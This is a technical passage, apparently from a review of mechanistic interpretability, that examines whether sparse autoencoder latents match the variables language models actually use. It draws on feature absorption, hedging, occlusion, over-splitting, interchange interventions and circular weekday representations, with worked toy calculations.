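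This is the best evidence so far that SAEs recover something stable. The result looks better than the 30 percent of Paulo and Belrose partly because the test is easier. It compares only decoder directions, and it covers the latents of a small dictionary, which tend to be the common ones. The theorems also assume more than is known to hold for language, where many combinations of features never occur. The vector from an embedding model is the network's final output, so the latents cannot be variables that the network goes on to use, however stable they are.

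### Could several dictionaries be right?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a set of activations may have several equally good descriptions. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues supports this reply. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two runs may therefore have found the same subspace but represented it with different directions.

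This is a good reply if the claim is only that a latent detects something, since two different latents can both mark French text. The claim that a latent *is* the variable the network uses requires more evidence. The two dictionaries described earlier both perfectly reconstruct $3u+2v+0.5w$, one with a latent for $w$ and the other with latents for the mixed directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. If we copy in values from a second input where the coefficient of $w$ is 0.8, the output, which is ten times that coefficient, should rise from 5 to 8. Copying the latent for $w$ gives 8, so the first dictionary passes. Copying the latent for $d_1$ gives 6.5, because half of the change is in $d_2$, so the second dictionary fails.

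A weaker reply is that the variable lies somewhere in the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_2$. This claim passes the test, because copying both latents together gives 8. But it doesn't identify which quantity in the plane the network uses, or justify labeling a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label, steer and edit latents one at a time, so a dictionary that is correct only for groups of latents would undermine its main uses.

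Stability alone cannot settle the identity claim. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, but nobody takes that as proof that a network computes with them. Instability also doesn't rule out the claim for a particular latent, because a latent that passes interchange tests is a variable even if the next training run misses it. Missed variables are a bigger problem for the absence claim. If another seed might have produced a latent for X, its absence from this dictionary is weak evidence that the network does not compute X.

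## The first letter of a word: a variable split across many latents

Anyone can check which letter a word starts with, so spelling provides a known answer in real text rather than in an artificial setting with planted features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used first letters to test hundreds of sparse autoencoders on language models.

Most of their tests use Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt gives the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The researchers took the residual-stream activations at the token "dog" and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. They passed the same activations through SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder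 direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a few, came clearly closer than the rest.

They compared latents and probes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall on words with the right letter, and recall is the share of those words on which the latent is active. No SAE matched the probes. Latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to be precise but missed many words, while those in high-L0 SAEs caught more words but were also active on wrong ones.

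### The word "short"

In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 is active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", so anyone reading its top examples would label it "short".

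Latent 1085 also carries the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the S direction in latent 1085. They ablated each latent in turn, setting it to zero, and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. But the model could have been working out the letter from the identity of the word, so they also removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model was relying on the part of the latent that lies along the S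 direction.

This is called feature absorption. The second ablation indicates that later layers use the same direction for "short" as for other S words, but the dictionary assigns that direction to different latents depending on the word. The latents therefore seem not to match the variable the network uses, although they still describe the input, since a latent for "short" implies the first letter.

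Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. In one SAE for layer 0, for example, one latent responds to lowercase "l" and another to uppercase "L". A probe using both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe using only one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues see little harm in such splitting, because both latents are easy to find and label. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned, because if separate latents cover commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary may have no latent for punctuation in general, which could be the category the model uses.

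Chanin and colleagues also tried an edit close to an interchange intervention. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its usual value. If these latents were the variable the model uses, the model should then name the new letter. In the best SAEs, for layers 7 to 9, the edit often worked, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain this, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already zero, but the researchers did not check whether the unaffected words were cases of absorption.

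### Why sparsity causes absorption

Let $f_1$ be the direction for a general "parent" feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ the direction for a "child" feature, such as "short", which occurs only when the parent does. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose also that the parent is present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbed dictionary, the child's latent has the direction $f_1+f_2$, and the parent's latent does not activate when the child is present.

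| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training under an L0 penalty favours the absorbed one. The absorbed dictionary is an extreme case of the earlier identity for "fruit" and "apple". With $\lambda=-1$, which that version excluded, the general latent's activation falls to zero.

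The L1 penalty, which adds up activations instead of counting latents, also favours absorption. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The child's latent has the direction $f_2+\delta f_1$, and the parent's latent has activation $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, because

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2.$$

The average L1 penalty is

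$$0.20\times 1+0.05\,(2-\delta)=0.30-0.05\,\delta,$$

which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

This proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, which reduces its activation. If the direction must have length 1, the activation becomes $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The average penalty still falls as $\delta$ rises, but only to about 0.271. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up by the same group, found this behavior in trained SAEs. The absorbing latent had an activation of 1.42 when both features were present, close to the predicted $\sqrt{2}$. When all the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly.

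TopK-style SAEs absorb features even though they have no sparsity penalty, because leaving one latent inactive lets the SAE use another to represent something else. Transcoders are also trained to be sparse, so they can absorb features for the same reason.

Absorption can also be partial. A single latent for $f_1+f_2$ always adds the two features in equal amounts, which causes errors if their strengths vary. In a toy SAE where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent made up the difference. Its activation was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone at full strength, 0.22 when the child was also present, and zero when the child was present and the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption occurred even when the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time. The parent's latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present, and in the follow-up, making the L1 penalty four times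 as strong reduced it to zero.

A dictionary can also lose the children and keep the parent. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when this is cheaper for a group of $k$ related features that are active together. Replacing $k$ child latents with one parent latent saves $k-1$ latents but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each child, where $\alpha$ is the strength of what distinguishes it from the parent. The replacement lowers the loss when the penalty per latent exceeds

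$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For two children with $\alpha=0.5$, this threshold is 0.5.

### Circuits for the letter E

A circuit that includes only the latents that matter most on average can leave out the one that matters most for a particular word. A later experiment measured how often this happens for words that start with E, using the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for layer 5. For each of 5,000 prompts, the researchers estimated every latent's contribution to the answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's score for E. On average, two latents contributed about ten times as much as any other, so a sparse circuit would probably keep only those two. But in about 20 percent of prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different latent contributed the most.

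These other latents were nearly at right angles to the two main ones. Only 6 percent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main latent, compared with almost a quarter of all latents in the dictionary. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would also give roughly a quarter, so the overlap was lower than chance. This seems different from the case of "short", where the absorbing latent clearly carried part of the main latent's direction. The researchers suggest that these may be backup latents, which take over when the main two are inactive, but they did not test this.

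The experiment covered one letter and one SAE, and it estimated the latents' contributions instead of measuring them by ablation. The researchers also did not run the model with only the two main latents, so the 20 percent is not an error rate, and the model might still answer many of those prompts correctly. But the result shows why a circuit's average score is not enough, since a circuit could explain most of the behaviour across a set of prompts and still omit the most important latent for one prompt in five.

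### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latent for each letter, or several if the letter is split. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each active latent. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

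Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0. A larger SAE has room for more latents for single words, each of which can absorb the first letter.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It misses words for which two or more latents share the direction, and it misses partial absorption, because a main latent that is even weakly active counts as working. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention moves information about the letter from the word to the position where the model answers, so ablations at the word then have little effect. Chanin and colleagues describe a version without ablation, which measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This version works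 at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses those contributions.

Both versions also need a probe, which requires labelled examples. Spelling labels are easy to get, but there may be none for behaviours such as deception, where the researchers consider absorption a more serious problem.

### Hedging and the choice of L0

Absorption is worse in larger dictionaries, but smaller ones have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. If two features are correlated and the dictionary has a latent for only one of them, that latent will contain part of the other.

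The parent and child from the earlier example show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent. If its direction is exactly $f_1$, it reconstructs the parent and misses the child, so the average squared error is 0.05. Now tilt the direction toward $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$. The average error becomes

$$0.20\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta=0.5$, or $\theta\approx 13^\circ$. The error is then about 0.038, and the latent contains 0.24 of the child for every 1 of the parent. With the same frequencies, the single-latent SAE that the researchers trained had a ratio of about one quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way.

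| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Result | The general latent is silent on some cases | The latent contains part of another feature |
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Relation between features | One (almost) always implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |

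To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents had lost components along the new directions. They subtracted the change that random directions would show. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present in the largest, which had 65,536. One added latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in those links.

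An L0 that is too low has a similar effect, even if the dictionary has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features, and its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. In a smaller test, an SAE that started from the correct features moved away from them during training because its L0 was slightly too low. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and at a low L0 this would make the correct dictionary look worse than a wrong one. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

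Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. But latents that mix features tend to have similar directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the L0 below which average similarity rises sharply. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this was around 200, where sparse probing also worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the one with latent 6510 has an L0 of 59. The right value may differ between concepts. In the absorption study, the first-letter latents had their highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best L0 also varied between letters.

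### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for several values of $m$. Leaving out a small term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2,$$

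where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. If a general latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not, the general latent has to be active on "short", because nothing else at that level can supply the S direction.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent instead of 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train. The model predicted text about as well with reconstructions from either kind of SAE, at least at higher L0. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from the training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

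But the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so their latents become hedged. In the example above, an inner level containing only the parent's latent has an average squared error of 0.10 if that latent is absorbed, 0.05 if it is faithful and 0.038 if it is hedged. The new loss therefore penalises absorption but doesn't favour the faithful latent. *Broken Latents*, another follow-up by the absorption group, reported this mixing in a single-latent SAE and warned against expecting Matryoshka SAEs to solve the problem completely.

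Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel out by giving the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, when they gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, they got better results on sparse probing and splitting than with an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. They don't expect one weight to suit every feature.

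Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has weakened. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin later found both scores unreliable. Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption rate, which measures a specific fault rather than overall quality. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features best of five designs, although they reconstructed the activations poorly.

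A simpler remedy is to tie the weights, making each latent's encoder and decoder directions identical. Absorption requires them to differ, because the parent's encoder has to exclude the child while its decoder does not. Tying the weights removed absorption in the first toy models but made reconstruction worse when there were more features than dimensions. *Broken Latents* found that tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B still showed similar problems, and that in toy models they failed when there were fewer latents than features.

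Researchers proposed several more remedies in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, which reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. *C²R* adds a penalty calculated over each batch of training examples. This penalty could be too weak for features that rarely appear in a batch, but on Gemma-2-2B the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no worse than common letters such as C and S. Like the Matryoshka study, *Tree SAE* and *C²R* measure absorption on first letters, so it is less clear how well these methods work for concepts that are harder to label.

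## Names in a sentence: dictionaries compared with variables found under supervision

The first-letter tests compare latents with one known property at a time. For a small task involving names, researchers already had an account of how a model reaches its answer, including which quantities its parts pass to each other, so they could compare dictionaries with the variables of a working circuit.

GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how the model does it. Most of the computation happens in attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, each of which copies information from some tokens to others. Several heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record both the name and whether it came first or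 second. Other heads bring this information to the last token, where it makes "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

The circuit therefore uses three variables: the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John) and the order in which the two names first appear.

### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these variables to build a dictionary by hand and then measured how close SAEs come to it. They assumed that an activation $a$ in one of the circuit's heads is roughly an average plus one vector for each variable:

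$$a\approx\bar a+u_{\text{object}}+u_{\text{subject}}+u_{\text{order}}.$$

To get the vector for "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged the activations over all prompts where this is true and subtracted the overall average $\bar a$. The subject and the order vary independently of the indirect object in their prompts, so their contributions cancel out. To change Mary to Mike in an activation $a$, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's, which gives $a-u_{\text{Mary}}+u_{\text{Mike}}$. They computed such vectors for 26 heads from 20,000 prompts with 216 names.

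The choice of variables is a testable hypothesis about the network. When the researchers described each prompt by its first, second and third name instead, the sums approximated the model's behaviour poorly. When they gave each name a separate vector for each order, the more complicated dictionary produced nearly the same reconstructions as the simple one.

They scored dictionaries on three tests. For approximation, they replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remained. For control, they edited one variable and compared the model's next word with the result of a true swap, in which the activation comes from a prompt that has the new value. For interpretability, they looked for latents whose activity fits a simple description, such as "the indirect object is Mary", and scored the fit by F1.

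The supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test by construction, and it also did well on the other two tests. In a first version of the study, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) released under the same title, the dictionary's edits agreed with the true swap more than 80 percent of the time. Edits to the subject were hard to judge because the model often gave the same answer without them.

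The SAEs in that first version did less well. Those trained only on the task's sentences gave a usable approximation, and changing up to six of their latents could edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and some of these edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction. They edited no better than SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen directions.

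The latents were easier to interpret than to edit with. Many fit a description with an F1 above 0.8, and the kinds of latents in each head agreed with the role Wang and colleagues had assigned it. But the latents often didn't match the supervised vectors one to one. In one name mover head, one latent responded only to "Ashley", while another responded to 23 names, about half of which start with E.

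### Occlusion

Head 0 in layer 10 is a name mover. Its query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, contains both names. Ablating either name changes the model's preference for the right answer, which averages 3.3, by about 0.5, so the two matter about equally.

SAEs trained on this query learned latents mostly for names as indirect objects. Makelov and colleagues tried dictionaries with up to 8,192 latents, far more than 216 names in two roles require, and varied the sparsity penalty over a hundredfold range. At the best setting, 85 percent of names had a latent that identified them as the indirect object with an F1 of at least 0.5, but only 10 percent had one that identified them as the subject.

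They call this occlusion, and it would mislead anyone who traced a circuit from the latents. The head avoids John partly because the subject's name in the query interacts with the same name where John first appears. A graph without latents for subjects would omit this connection or assign it to an error node.

The supervised vectors for indirect objects are only slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether length causes occlusion, the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the SAEs found. They also built a toy model in which each activation is the sum of two random vectors, one from a set of longer vectors and one from a set of shorter vectors. The average length in each set matched the real head. The SAEs easily found a latent for each of the longer vectors but were less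 successful with the shorter ones.

A short calculation shows how a small difference in length can matter so much. Suppose an activation contains a vector of length $A$, and an SAE with an L1 penalty can either give it a latent or leave it out. Leaving it out costs $A^2$ in squared error. With a latent, shrinkage reduces the activation to $A-\lambda/2$, and the error and penalty together come to $\lambda A-\lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore lowers the loss by

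$$A^2-\lambda A+\frac{\lambda^2}{4}=\left(A-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

as long as $A$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Otherwise the latent stays off. With $\lambda=4$, a latent for a vector of length 3 lowers the loss by 1, and a latent for a vector of length 2.5 lowers it by 0.25. A difference of 20 percent in length has become a fourfold difference in benefit. With $\lambda$ between 5 and 6, only the longer vector gets a latent. The vectors' effects on the network's output do not enter the calculation.

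Length probably doesn't fully explain the gap. In the toy model, the gap appeared under a strict criterion, an F1 above 0.9, and disappeared as the criterion became looser. In the real head, it was large even with an F1 threshold of 0.5. Weakening the penalty to a fifth of its best setting didn't help either, and the SAEs found latents for at most 6 percent of the subjects.

### Over-splitting

In the same query, the order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents. Each is active on a small set of prompts that share the same order but nothing else obvious, and the sets hardly overlap. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. When a latent for "L" splits into one for upper case and one for lower case, each still has a clear meaning. Here, a circuit for one prompt would include a latent that nobody can label, and a circuit for another prompt with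 the same order might include a different one.

SAEs with different seeds or training sets found similar latents more often than chance, so overfitting is not the only cause. A second toy model suggests another. Its activations form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. The natural description has two latents, one for each cloud. But the centres are only 4 apart, while a typical point lies about 10 from its centre. The average squared length of an activation is 104, and only 5 of this lies along the line through the centres. An SAE with only the directions of $\mu$ and $-\mu$ therefore leaves an average squared error of at least 99.

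The researchers compared this SAE with one whose 1,000 directions were random samples from the clouds. The larger SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty they tried, presumably because it also reconstructs some of the scatter. More training data would not change this, because they estimated the loss for unlimited data.

Makelov and colleagues don't consider over-splitting a clear failure, because the sparsest description of the activations may not include a two-valued variable. This is a fair defence of the SAE as a compact description, but it doesn't help explain what the circuit computes. The circuit uses three variables, one of which is the order of the names, and no single latent tracks that order.

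A feature that occupies several dimensions can be split among far more latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) planted such features and counted how many latents of a TopK SAE supplied 90 percent of the contribution to each. For 16-dimensional features, the average was about 32 latents at an L0 of 64 and about 647 at an L0 of 32.

### Steering with better SAEs

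The 2024 study used ordinary L1 SAEs that had not been tuned for editing. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, repeated the editing test with newer designs and a simple rule for choosing the SAEs whose edits worked best. TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionary. They were also competitive in the 2025 version of the original study, although each edit could exchange only two latents and only three were active per activation. In another task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a year so that it comes after one already mentioned. Exchanging two latents in this task reproduced the result of a true swap 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for no edit.

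These results show that an SAE can separate a name or the order from the rest of the activation well enough to change it, but not that any latent is the variable. The editing procedure has access to the target activation and, for each prompt, chooses the latents that bring the edit closest to it. If the order is spread over ten latents, the procedure can use whichever one is active. The edits were less successful when the researchers chose latents by their labels instead.

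Makelov and colleagues describe an extreme case of the problem, in which a dictionary has one latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 93,000 in all. Any edit could then be made perfectly by exchanging a single latent, even though the dictionary would not separate the names from each other or from their order. To detect this, they also measure how much of the activation each edit replaces.

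The comparison covers edits to the indirect object and the order but not to the subject, so the reply does not address occlusion. The reply also depends on SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, so someone has to know in advance which sentences matter. The researchers also trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary training text of a small story-writing model. The model had to continue a sentence about a child who loved an animal and a sport. Changing up to eight latents did not produce the full effect of a supervised edit.

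### Learning where a variable is

Averaging requires labels for every value of a variable. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search instead starts from a hypothesis about how the variable affects the output and learns a rotation that fits that hypothesis.

Mueller and colleagues apply the method to questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four lettered options. Their hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The search for the position variable has five steps:

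1. Choose a base question whose right answer is, say, the fourth option, and a source question whose right answer is the second. Use different letters for the options in each.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same layer and at corresponding tokens.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. If the columns of $Q$ are the $k$ directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1, the result is

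$$h'=h_b+QQ^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

4. Continue the base run from $h'$. If the coordinates hold the position, the model should give the letter of the second option in the base question. If they hold the answer itself, it should give the right letter from the source question.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted letter more likely, without changing the model's weights. Repeat this for many pairs of questions, then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

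The researcher has to choose $k$, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too.

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the subspace holds a single variable. In the original study, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but it contained separate parts that represented the identities of the words. Swapping the words also swaps the relation between them, so the test could not distinguish a representation of the relation from representations of the words. A subspace for whether two inputs are equal did not separate into representations of the individual inputs.

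### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark compares learned subspaces with neurons and SAE latents as places to find a variable. "Neurons" here means the plain coordinates of the activation vector. For both neurons and latents, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. They took the SAEs from public collections for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are some of the interchange intervention accuracies, in percent, each at the method's best layer:

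| Variable and model | Learned subspace | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions, Gemma | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Answer position, colour questions, Llama | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer position, school science questions, Gemma | 88 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city, Gemma | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
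| Carry in addition, Llama | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Learned subspaces should do best, because only this method constructs its directions to fit the hypothesis. Comparing latents with neurons is fairer. Latents did about as well as neurons for the continent and worse in the other five rows. For the answer position, swapping latents also did worse than swapping the whole vector at its best layer, but better when averaged over all layers. Part of the variable may be in the reconstruction error, which swapping latents does not transfer.

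The latents were 10 points behind the neurons on the school science questions, which provide 2,251 training examples. The colour questions provide only 110, which may be too few for choosing among thousands of latents, but a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation for the science result. Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively, so the exact gaps may change.

They looked for the subject's name and its position in four of the heads that steer the name movers away from John, but they did not test SAEs on the names task. Learned subspaces predicted the effects of swaps better than whole heads did, which suggests that the circuit holds the name and the position separately.

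Later methods have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama, this raised accuracy for a city's country from 64 to 79 percent, but accuracy for the carry stayed at 65 percent.

Other unsupervised methods can also do better than SAEs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents one that describes an activation by the centre of the region it lies in and by directions specific to that region. With a mask to select the relevant units, as for SAEs, the method beat the unsupervised baselines on the colour questions and the city attributes and was often competitive with supervised methods. So the lack of labels doesn't seem to explain the poor scores of SAE latents.

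### Can a trained subspace create the effect?

Gradient descent looks for any directions that produce the predicted output, including ones the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first equals the variable, 0 or 1, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Take $(0,0)$ as the base and $(1,0)$ as the source, and swap along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

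$$h'=(0,0)+\tfrac12(1,1)=(0.5,\,0.5).$$

The second coordinate now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes. The search seems to have found the variable, although the network does not use it at this location. Testing on new pairs would not reveal the error, because the same swap works on them too.

Swapping the whole vector would expose it. The result is $(1,0)$, where the second coordinate is still 0, so the output does not change. This is one reason to report the whole-vector scores in the table. At the answer position in Gemma, swapping the whole vector reached 77 percent in the best layer, so at least there the effect does not depend on a specially trained direction. The check is less useful when a vector holds several variables, because swapping the whole vector changes all of them.

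More flexible methods make the problem worse. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. They call for more controls. The carry results are somewhat reassuring because they show that the search does not always find the variable researchers look for. In Gemma, every method was at chance, and in Llama, the nonlinear version did no better than the original.

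The supervised dictionary of Makelov and colleagues largely avoids the objection, because they calculated its vectors as averages instead of optimising them to change the output. They prove that, with enough data, these vectors shrink to zero for any variable that a linear probe cannot detect. In the two-coordinate example, the averages for 0 and 1 differ only in the first coordinate, so an edit based on them would correctly have no effect. In GPT-2 Small, edits based on averages usually had the same effect as a true swap. This makes it likely that the order is a real variable in the circuit, even though the SAEs split it into latents without a clear meaning.

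## Weekdays, numbers and line lengths: variables that lie on curves

In the names task, the variables were choices from a list, such as Mary or John. Some other variables have values that follow an order or a cycle, and networks often arrange these values along a curve, which takes up at least two dimensions. A latent has only one direction, so a dictionary has to cover the curve with several latents, each active on one stretch of it. Researchers call this tiling.

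### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such variables by grouping SAE latents. Latents that cover different parts of the same curve should often have similar directions, so the researchers linked latents with high cosine similarity and treated each linked group as a cluster. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and examined the shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster, and two other clusters showed the same pattern for months and for years of the 20th century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

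Some clusters only combine several one-dimensional features. To exclude them, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if a rotation can split it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. They ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a score based on this definition, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. It is unclear why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

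They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the weekday token, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It also worked with the plane that the SAE cluster had found in layer 8 of Mistral. The new answer scored an average of 2.01 higher than the old one with this plane, and 2.58 higher with a plane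 fitted using labels. When they tried the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32, but the labelled plane had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that the SAE may have found the more robust plane.

### Removing a day is not changing it

If Monday is day 0, the seven days lie at

$$c_d=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

Four latents could describe every point in this plane, two for each axis because activations cannot be negative. Monday would need one active latent and every other day would need two, for an average of 1.86. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, every day needs only one, and the average L1 penalty falls from 1.27 to 1. Both kinds of sparsity penalty therefore favour tiling the circle with seven latents over using four.

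Each of the seven latents detects its day perfectly. But suppose a researcher wants to change Monday to Tuesday:

| Edit | Resulting point | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Set "Monday" to 0 | (0, 0) | The centre, equally far from all seven days |
| Set "Tuesday" to 1 and leave "Monday" on | (1.62, 0.78) | Halfway between the two days, 1.8 times as far out |
| Do both | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday |

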